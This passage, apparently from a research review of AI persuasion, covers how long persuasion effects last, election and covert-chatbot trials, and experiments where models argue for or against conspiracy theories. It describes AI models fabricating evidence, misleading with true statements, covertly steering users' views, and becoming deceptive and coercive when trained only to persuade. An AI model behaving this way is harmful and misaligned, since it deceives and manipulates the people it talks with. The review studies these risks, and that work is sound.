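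The donation effect did not last either. About four and a half months after the original experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

The AI kept 14% of its original effect on opinion and the human persuaders kept 5%, so the AI's effect did not fade faster. There was good reason to expect that it would, because long, rapid messages leave readers little time to examine the claims, and opinions formed without much thought tend to be less stable. The small remaining effect also suggests that participants weren't merely trying to please the researchers, since that motive should not have lasted for months. The researchers registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so its result deserves slightly less confidence.

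More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study led by Hackenburg, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Together with the 14% left after five to ten months, this suggests that much of the loss happens in the first few weeks.

Reductions in conspiracy belief lasted better, with no significant rebound after two months in the original DebunkBot experiment. This may be because people keep hearing new arguments about public policy, while someone who has learned why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may remember the reason. That is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models and participants. Following up with the conspiracy believers after ten months would give a much better idea of whether using AI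 to promote true beliefs has lasting value.

### Persuasion during elections

Mid-campaign voters have already heard many arguments, so they should be harder to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

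More than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the AI moved ratings of the candidates by about ten points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In a smaller US experiment on legalising psychedelics, the AI moved opinion by roughly 10 to 14 points. American voters had probably formed firmer opinions of Trump and Harris than of a ballot measure on psychedelics. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

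*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. AI was also more persuasive than advertisements in these experiments. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Some of this advantage comes from the format. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same AI. But a conversation takes several minutes of a person's attention, while an advertisement can reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot. A campaign gains little from four times the effect per person if a hundred times as many people see the advertisement.

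### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

An AI could slip its arguments into conversations people are already having with it, so it wouldn't need to get their attention first. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

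Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people giving a particular answer. The percentage-point figures can't be compared directly with the 0–100 ratings in the other experiments.

The trial shows that a chatbot can be in regular contact with people for two months and still hardly change their views on a subject they didn't come to discuss. It doesn't show that honesty is twenty times as persuasive as secrecy, because the two conditions also differed in other ways. The covert chatbot could promote the policy only when it came up, which may not have happened often, whereas the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so its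 effect probably had less time to fade.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into a persuasive conversation. The same limit applies to anyone who hopes to correct false beliefs by quietly adjusting a general assistant. On this evidence, doing so would change each user's beliefs very little.

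### Has AI persuasion appeared in the real world?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI were an extraordinary persuader, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. He looked for them in the US midterm elections of November 2026, where campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful Republican persuasion should have produced a late swing toward the Republicans.

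A few campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those, or about two or three of every thousand targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as people did in the British experiments, the average across all targeted voters would have moved by only about 0.2 points.

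Foreign influence operations have not done much better. In OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely they spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is unusually easy in experiments because participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source.

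The low response to the campaign chatbot is the best evidence here, because it measures whether people choose to talk to a chatbot at all, a step that experiments skip. The election results are much weaker evidence. Viewers can't argue with an AI-generated advertisement, so we can't infer much from its failure about how well conversation persuades. A party that lost badly might also have done even worse without its advertising. Polls miss for many reasons, and a persuasive effect of half a point couldn't be detected within a four-point error.

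Linch, writing a month before Tadepalli, thinks that experiments may understate how persuasive AI can be, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers let it try. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the Zurich team's bots reached about the 98th percentile on r/changemyview. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since the second is based on the forum's awards rather than contractors' ratings. The posters had also invited argument, so the result is compatible with Tadepalli's view that AI persuades people who are willing to listen.

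Linch's view is closer to Tadepalli's than this argument suggests, and Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include getting attention and building relationships as well as winning arguments.

#### Getting attention and keeping it

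Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. AI mainly improves the second step. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate from this research that includes the cost of reaching people. Persuading one voter would cost $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

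People outside experiments also hear from the other side, and may have heard that a chatbot is biased against their party. When DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave Americans this warning about ChatGPT, the chatbot's effect on an economic misconception fell by 28%, and people argued back more. Anyone using AI to promote true beliefs on a contested subject should expect opponents to make this accusation, whether or not it is fair. Most of the effect remained despite the warning, so accusations of bias may do more damage by discouraging people from starting a conversation.

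It may become easier for AI to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that social media users bring AI into public arguments. A campaign chatbot that texts strangers is therefore a poor model for an assistant that people go to with their own questions. Tadepalli's evidence from 2026 is a good reason to doubt that AI persuasion has already changed elections, but a weaker reason to expect that it never will.

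### Persuaders that people choose to use

A debunking bot with willing users avoids the main obstacle that stopped the campaign chatbots. Its users have come for an argument and know what it is for, like the people who had the open conversation in the trial by Velez and colleagues. The large effects in experiments are therefore a better guide to what such a bot could do for each user than to what a propagandist could do with unwanted messages. But unpaid visitors may not stay for 14 minutes, the length of a typical conversation in the British research.

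Because effects fade, timing matters. A parent who will decide this week whether to vaccinate a child needs accurate beliefs until the appointment, so a conversation that day could be worthwhile even if little of its effect lasted the year. A bot meant to change someone's general outlook would probably need that person to return, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would preserve or add to the effect. An operator could also give users a short written record of the evidence, with sources, to consult once they have forgotten the conversation.

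Whoever controls a popular assistant still has the advantage of reach. If the 1-point shift from covert persuasion held across 100 million users, the balance of opinion would move by a million people. A 21-point shift among 100,000 people, about as many as had visited DebunkBot's website by 2025, would move it by 21,000. An honest persuader that people have to seek out can therefore affect each of them much more and still have a smaller total effect than a slight, hidden bias in a product that people use every day.

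## Whether true claims are easier to argue than false ones

If true claims are easier to argue than false ones, then giving everyone a more persuasive AI would help truth on balance, even if some people used it to lie. If they aren't, the outcome depends on who uses the AI and which side they argue. Experiments suggest that truth has little or no advantage with undecided people. It has some advantage with people who are already confident of the right answer, and a larger advantage in what people are willing to say in public.

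### Why truth might have an advantage

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, who can present stronger evidence and cite more experts. Symmetric weapons work equally well for either side. A punch lands equally hard whoever is in the right, and a skilled film-maker can produce a moving documentary for a health agency or a tobacco company. A side that relies on symmetric weapons wins only "by coincidence", for example because it happened to hire the better film-maker.

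AI could strengthen the advantage that true claims have in argument. When anyone can produce arguments with almost no effort, the quality of the arguments should matter more, and a true claim usually has more good evidence supporting it. A false claim is also likely to conflict with something the listener already knows.

On the other hand, a liar can invent better evidence than an honest speaker can find. Someone explaining contrails honestly has to talk about soot and humidity, while a liar could make up a leaked memo and a pilot's confession. Invented evidence fails if listeners recognize it as invented, but people in the British experiments on political persuasion could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

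Alexander's argument also gives AI persuaders less support than it first seems to, because he claims an advantage for truth only in ideal conditions, which he says may never occur in real life. His minimum standards for a productive debate include two people who each accept that the other might convince them, and a way to look up simple facts. A chatbot instructed to defend one conclusion fails the first standard, and someone who hears a dozen new claims in five minutes has little time to look them up.

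### One model arguing both sides

The most direct test comes from four experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. The AI then argued either against the theory (debunking) or for it, which the researchers call bunking. Starting with undecided people made the two groups alike. Committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways, so comparing them would have been less informative.

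The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 1-point advantage for debunking to a 4-point advantage for bunking.

The second experiment used the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to the public. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9, again too close to tell which had the larger effect. The model's safeguards did almost nothing to prevent bunking, since it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of those conversations.

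Participants also seemed to like the bunking AI more, perhaps because it agreed with a suspicion they already half held, which the debunking AI challenged. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after bunking. The second experiment gave similar ratings, though the difference in trust was less certain. One sentence in the paper says that ratings were higher for debunking across all four experiments combined, but this contradicts the paper's abstract and the results above, so the figures for the separate experiments are safer to rely on.

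People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, whichever side it argued. Greater public trust in AI would therefore make both honest and dishonest persuaders more effective.

The results of an older experiment were even less favorable to true claims. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) had 1,192 people judge trivia statements or news headlines with an AI's help. The AI's deceptive explanations changed their beliefs more than its honest ones did.

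### Requiring the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This constraint left debunking about as effective as before, at 11.0 points, but reduced the effect of bunking to 4.6 points. According to an automated fact-check, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% in bunking conversations and hardly changed in debunking ones, where it was already below 5%.

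The constraint reduced the effect of bunking in two ways. In about 15% of bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In these conversations, it often started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When the model did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as the unconstrained version, which implies an effect of about 7.6 points. On these figures, weaker arguments account for roughly 4 of the 7 points that bunking lost, and the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory account for the other 3.

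A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that many undecided people talk with persuasive AIs, and that a proportion *q* of them meet a debunker while the rest meet a bunker. With the standard model, average belief in conspiracy theories falls if:

12.9*q* > 11.9(1 − *q*)

Without the truth constraint, debunkers need to reach a share *q* of the audience above 48%, or about as many people as bunkers do. The constraint changes the condition to 11.0*q* > 4.6(1 − *q*), which lowers the share debunkers need to reach to about 30%.

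The constraint can therefore give truth an advantage it didn't have before, but only if everyone's AI follows it. Costello and colleagues present the constraint as a proof of concept, not a defence against determined misuse. They didn't preregister this experiment separately, although it repeated the preregistered design of the second experiment with different instructions.

### Misleading people with true statements

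Even with the truth constraint, bunking raised belief by 4.6 points. False claims that got past the constraint can't explain all of this increase, because belief also rose in the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The AI was paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression.

An AI could mislead someone about chemtrails using only true statements. It could say that the CIA once ran a secret mind-control programme, that aircraft spray chemicals over the United States, and that some of the trails behind planes last for hours and spread across the sky. These statements make the chemtrail theory seem plausible because the AI has left out that the spraying planes fly low and carry things like pesticides, and that long-lasting trails form when the air is humid. A fact-checker who checked each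 statement separately would mark all three as true and miss the omissions.

Costello and colleagues describe paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as a gap between local truth (the accuracy of each claim) and global truth (the accuracy of the conclusion). Detecting it is much harder than checking each claim, because a checker has to judge what a well-informed person would have added and whether it would change the listener's mind. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), two researchers coded conversations and agreed less often about misleading statements than about any other feature.

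The same study suggests that AI palters mainly when it can't lie. Its models were allowed to say false things, and only 1.4% of the study's conversations, which included some with human persuaders, contained misleading statements but no false ones. Stricter rules against false claims may therefore push a dishonest operator towards paltering, which is less effective but harder to catch. Ordinary training may also encourage paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training models on human feedback made it more frequent and more harmful.

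Persuaders that promote true beliefs can also mislead with true statements. Requiring each claim to be true limits how they can argue, but it doesn't guarantee that their conclusion is true. A debunking bot could pass a claim-by-claim check while leaving out every fact that hurts its case, and if its operator were wrong about the theory it was debunking, the check wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Four models from 2026

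The first version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) covered only GPT-4o. By July 2026, the researchers had added a fourth experiment, which used four newer models with their normal safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the four usually followed their instructions. The table compares them with the versions of GPT-4o.

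| Model | Rise in belief from bunking (points) | Fall in belief from debunking (points) | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Averaged across the three newer models, bunking and debunking had almost identical effects, at about 20 points each, though Claude was better at bunking and Gemini at debunking. Both effects were much larger than GPT-4o's, perhaps partly because the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation.

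Being free to lie evidently helped GPT-4o, but lying more often didn't make a model more persuasive. Of the three newer models, Claude had the lowest proportion of false claims and the largest bunking effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also found some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasive AI and not the cause of its success.

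The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and argued against it in most of the others. In this bunking condition, participants' belief fell by 14.0 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. A capable model can therefore favour the truth without the user instructing it to. This depends on how the developer built the model, so a competitor's model or the next version may not do the same.

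This behaviour varies across models and topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on topics such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of its bunking conversations, so a model that refuses the most extreme requests may still spread milder falsehoods.

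Models that anyone can download are a further problem, because no company can require their users to keep a truth constraint. *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs* (Begmuratov, 2026), a five-week student project, asked four such models to promote 100 conspiracy claims, and they tried to do so in 85% to 100% of cases. The project measured only how often the models tried, not whether they would have convinced anyone.

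Most people who ask a chatbot about a rumour haven't told it to mislead them. NPR found that popular chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda when asked about it without such an instruction. Ordinary users may therefore see a truth advantage that disappears when someone sets up the same model to deceive them.

### Where debunking did better

Although bunking and debunking changed average belief by similar amounts, debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while bunking moved 7% that far. Bunking more often produced small increases. The fourth experiment showed the same pattern. Bunking seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs.

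Part of this difference may come from the scale. Participants in the first experiment started at 55 on average, so they had slightly more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can drop by 40 points but can't gain 40. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which is more than two to one, but it makes the gap weaker evidence that truth is better at completely changing people's minds.

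#### Correcting the falsehoods

Corrections did more than undo the effect of bunking. The most dramatic case is the participant in the second experiment whose confidence in the chemtrails theory rose from 49% to 99% and then fell to 10%. As GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, this participant went from saying that the spraying "looks like it affects more than behavior" to saying that "we need to stand up to people in power". The correction explained that the trails people often see are contrails, and it left the participant 39 points less confident than at the start.

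The average participant's belief changed much less. In the same experiment, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points after bunking, leaving it 3.2 points below its starting level. In the first experiment, belief ended 5.8 points below where it began.

These corrections had advantages that few corrections have outside a study. They came straight after the false claims, and participants had to confirm that they had read and understood a notice that the AI might have fabricated evidence. The correcting AI also had a transcript of the first conversation and the instructions given to the first AI. Belief may have fallen partly because people learned that the first AI had misled them, not only because of the new evidence. Someone who hears a false claim from a stranger's bot may get no correction, or get one weeks later from a source they don't trust.

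In the fourth experiment, people who had talked with the debunking AI also received a correction, and the effect of the debunking persisted. This is some evidence that corrections favour true beliefs and don't simply undo the effect of whatever an AI said before.

#### What people would post

The advantage of true claims was clearest in what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion likely to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion likely to share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

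Bunking had much less effect. Supportive posts increased by about 9 points after conversations with Claude or Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. There was no clear change with Gemini. When the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted sharing about three times as much as bunking did. The ratio was 28 to 1 across all participants, but that includes the many conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to bunk.

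Debunking made people less willing to share their theory even when it didn't lower their belief in it, perhaps because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This could limit the harm from AI-generated falsehoods, since a person who half believes a theory but doesn't repeat it will mislead fewer others.

However, the experiment measured only stated intentions to post, because Costello and colleagues thought it would be unethical to lead people to publish conspiracy theories. Earlier research has found such intentions to be an informative guide to real sharing. The experiment also left out committed believers, who may write many of the real posts and have less to lose among friends who agree with them.

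### People who are already confident

Truth may have the least advantage with undecided people, because they often know too little to recognize a bad argument. Jones and colleagues studied a wider range of confidence by using questions with known answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. After people answered, an AI adviser spent up to five minutes arguing for one of the two possible answers. The models were GPT-4.5 and, in the last experiment, GPT-5.

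The fairest comparison includes only conversations in which the AI disagreed with the person and its earlier record couldn't distort the result. In those conversations, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. This advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

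Nearly all of the difference came from people who were confident and right. The AI's estimated success in talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% when they were 50% confident to 60% when they were 90% confident. Among people who began with a wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which undecided people were equally easy to move either way. It also suggests that bunking would work less well on informed sceptics than debunking does on believers. Nobody has tested this with conspiracy theories, though, where identity and emotion matter more than in a physics puzzle.

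Confidence gives only limited protection because it is often misplaced. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

#### Where the advantage comes from

Some false claims are hard to defend for long. One question in the study asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day ten. The answer is day nine. When the AI had to argue for day five, it conceded 54% of the time. Across all the questions, the AI conceded in 8% of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 where it defended a right one.

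This source of advantage may shrink as models improve, because a more skilled persuader may be better at hiding the weaknesses of a false case. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most concessions. It succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for right answers and 63% of the time when arguing for wrong ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Human persuaders in the same experiment succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, respectively.

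The advantage may also come from models arguing better for claims they already accept, which in these experiments were nearly always true. If so, a developer could give a falsehood the advantage by training a model to accept it. But the human persuaders argued for right answers about equally well whether or not they had originally chosen them, which suggests that the truth itself helped somewhat.

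True claims seem to have an advantage only in conversation. In the third experiment, some people received only a one-line hint naming the supposed answer, and wrong hints worked at least as well as right ones. Among people who didn't learn the correct answers as they went along, conversation raised the AI's success from 25% to 81% when it was right and from 32% to 48% when it was wrong. McVerry's report of people trusting false answers more when a chatbot is conversational is compatible with this, because conversation makes false claims more persuasive too, though by less than it does true ones.

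#### When most people are already right

Even if true claims are easier to argue than false ones, AI persuasion may not make people more accurate overall. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while an AI tried to steer some of them. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Deception therefore lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, more than the 12.2 points that honest persuasion added.

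Honest persuasion had the larger effect in proportion to the answers it could change. Deception moved accuracy by more points, but there were many more right answers to spoil than wrong answers to fix. Honest persuasion eliminated 12.2 of the 29.8 points of error, or about 41%, while deception eliminated 15.1 of the 70.2 points of accuracy, or about 22%. The proportions for a second model, DeepSeek v3, were similar, at 34% and 23%. Some of the success of honest persuasion may have come from the fact that people with wrong answers were less sure of them.

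If an AI argued honestly half the time and dishonestly the other half, quiz takers would end up slightly less accurate than if it hadn't argued with them at all. On questions where most people are already right, honest persuaders can improve accuracy overall only if their arguments are much more persuasive than their opponents' or reach more people.

### Whether people stop trusting an AI that lies

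True claims could also gain an advantage over time if people learn to ignore persuaders that mislead them. Stafford argues that a model that pushes falsehoods will lose the trust it depends on. Liu and colleagues found some support for this. Over ten questions, people became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but showed no significant decline when it argued for right ones.

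Jones and colleagues found that this kind of learning depends on people discovering that the AI was wrong. In their third experiment, an AI adviser was either right or wrong four times in a row and then argued against a correct answer that the person had given confidently. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with the bad record changed their minds 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one with the good record. When they didn't see the answers, the rates were 48% for the adviser with the bad record and 38% for the one with the good record, a difference that could be due to chance. People had resisted some of the earlier false claims, but this didn't make them more suspicious of the adviser.

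Liars are therefore most likely to lose trust on subjects where mistakes soon become obvious, such as directions or computer code. People rarely get such clear feedback about history, politics or secret government programmes. Someone an AI has convinced that chemtrails are real can see trails in the sky for years without discovering that the AI lied.

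## What training a model to persuade does to its accuracy

An operator who wants people to believe the truth can choose which side its AI argues, and may also want it to argue more convincingly. One way to do this is persuasion tuning, which means training a model further, or selecting among its replies, so that it changes more minds. In the largest study of the subject, most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tuning could therefore undermine the operator's goal even as it makes the AI more persuasive.

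That study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in 2025. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in the UK, counting repeat participants each time. Most of them talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. A comparison group chatted about something harmless, such as dogs or phones.

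The researchers then checked the models' accuracy by having GPT-4o extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and a version with web search score each claim from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the AI's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted any claim that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims did. This is a lenient standard, and checking claims one at a time misses paltering (misleading people with true statements), so the models may have misled people more often than the figures suggest.

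### Imitating past successes or predicting new ones

The study tested two kinds of persuasion tuning. One was imitation, in which a model trains on past conversations that were unusually persuasive. The researchers removed conversations by the weakest persuaders, then kept the quarter of the rest in which people's opinions had moved furthest beyond what their background and starting opinion would predict. This left 9,270 conversations.

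Reply selection leaves the arguing model unchanged and adds a second model that predicts belief change. The researchers trained this predictor, a copy of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations. For each turn, the arguing model drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked the one with the largest predicted effect on the person's belief. Imitation also copies features of successful conversations that had nothing to do with their success. Selection instead optimises directly for belief change, so it will favour exaggeration whenever exaggeration seems likely to work.

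The table shows how each change affected persuasion and the share of claims that were accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply selection, open Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation, open Llama models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Reply selection, commercial models, third experiment | +0.8 | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

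Reply selection made the open models about a third more persuasive and slightly less accurate. It had much less effect on commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were similar and the predictor had little to choose between. In the second experiment, it had no detectable effect on commercial models.

Imitation made the Llama models more accurate, probably because they were copying a more accurate model rather than because persuasive conversations are truthful. Roughly three-quarters of the conversations eligible for copying came from GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the larger Llama model and 69% for the smaller one.

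Better training examples can apparently recover some of the accuracy lost through selection. When the researchers combined the two methods, the gains in persuasion roughly added up. If the effects on accuracy add up too, a Llama model with both kinds of tuning would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than the original, and its claims would be about 2.7 points more accurate.

The largest drop in accuracy came from changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o's training between August 2024 and March 2025, without the researchers' involvement. The share of accurate claims fell from 89% to 76%. OpenAI's methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible or whether persuasion had anything to do with it. A debunking bot that runs on a commercial model therefore needs its accuracy checked again after every update.

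Model size doesn't explain these losses. Among open models of different sizes given the same training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. But in the second experiment, about 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, compared with 17% for the much older and smaller GPT-3.5. GPT-4.5's lower accuracy probably came from its post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

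### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Persuasiveness depended on a model's instructions as well as its training. The most effective of the eight instructions, to argue from facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to tell stories did no better than the plain one. Using personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

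Telling the models to use facts also led them to make more false claims. Under this instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Both drops are several times larger than the one from reply selection, and neither involved training.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and tuning. Such an AI would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average AI in the study. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30.0% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. A listener would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

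If those seven claims help to change the person's mind, an operator who uses AI to promote true beliefs will lose some of the persuasive effect by removing them. The operator will lose little if they are only mistakes that pile up as a model says more.

The researchers tested this by telling the largest Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. It was 0.7 percentage points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The test is limited because the model hardly changed its behaviour. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, from about 25% to about 27%, so the two groups received almost the same mix of accurate and inaccurate claims.

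Comparing all the combinations of model, tuning and instruction is more informative. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only about 0.01 points more. The other experiments also gave no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones. These are correlations between group averages, but they agree with the test with the Llama model.

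However, false claims did seem to help in the 2026 comparison of AI with expert debaters, and the truth constraint greatly weakened GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories. The subject probably explains some of the difference in results. Both sides of a dispute about rail investment can cite plenty of true facts, but few true facts support the chemtrail theory. An AI that argues for a true conclusion should need falsehoods least, which would explain why the same constraint hardly affected debunking.

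The models may have made more mistakes when they had more to say because of how the instruction was worded. It told them to cite specific studies and to concentrate on new information that the user was unlikely to know. There are only so many well-known facts about a policy, and language models are less reliable about obscure ones. If this explanation is right, a debunking bot would be safer if it made a few familiar points and stopped, though the study didn't test that directly. A false statistic has the same effect on a listener whether it was a lie or a mistake.

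### Rewarding persuasion and accuracy together

Reply selection can only choose among things a model was already inclined to say, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model by making rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to test what a model learns when it is rewarded only for changing a listener's mind, and whether a better reward fixes the resulting misalignment.

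The training material came from 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor, and a larger one, rather than a person, played a juror. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and made its case over three rounds. After each round the juror gave a probability of conviction, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability. Because the evidence was fixed, any claim that nothing on the list supported could be counted as fabricated.

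Training made the models much more persuasive. When a juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. The larger model raised it by 37 points before training and by 86 afterwards. But fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also became more coercive, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

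The models gave false information more often after training against more sceptical jurors. The smaller model did so in 73% of trials after training against a juror who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials after training against one who started at 10%. The second case is more relevant to debunking bots, which mostly talk to people who start out disagreeing with them. The models also gave false information in roles they had not been trained on, including a nutritionist advising a patient.

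Some of the fabrication seems to have been unintentional. In one case, Francis Smith's 1804 trial for killing a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one of the unsupported statements was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. Wei and colleagues showed such statements to the prosecutor models and asked whether they were true. Models further along in training accepted more fabrications as fact, and they did worse when they answered in the role of prosecutor. An operator therefore can't rely on a persuasion-trained model to check its own claims.

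#### What the remedies achieved

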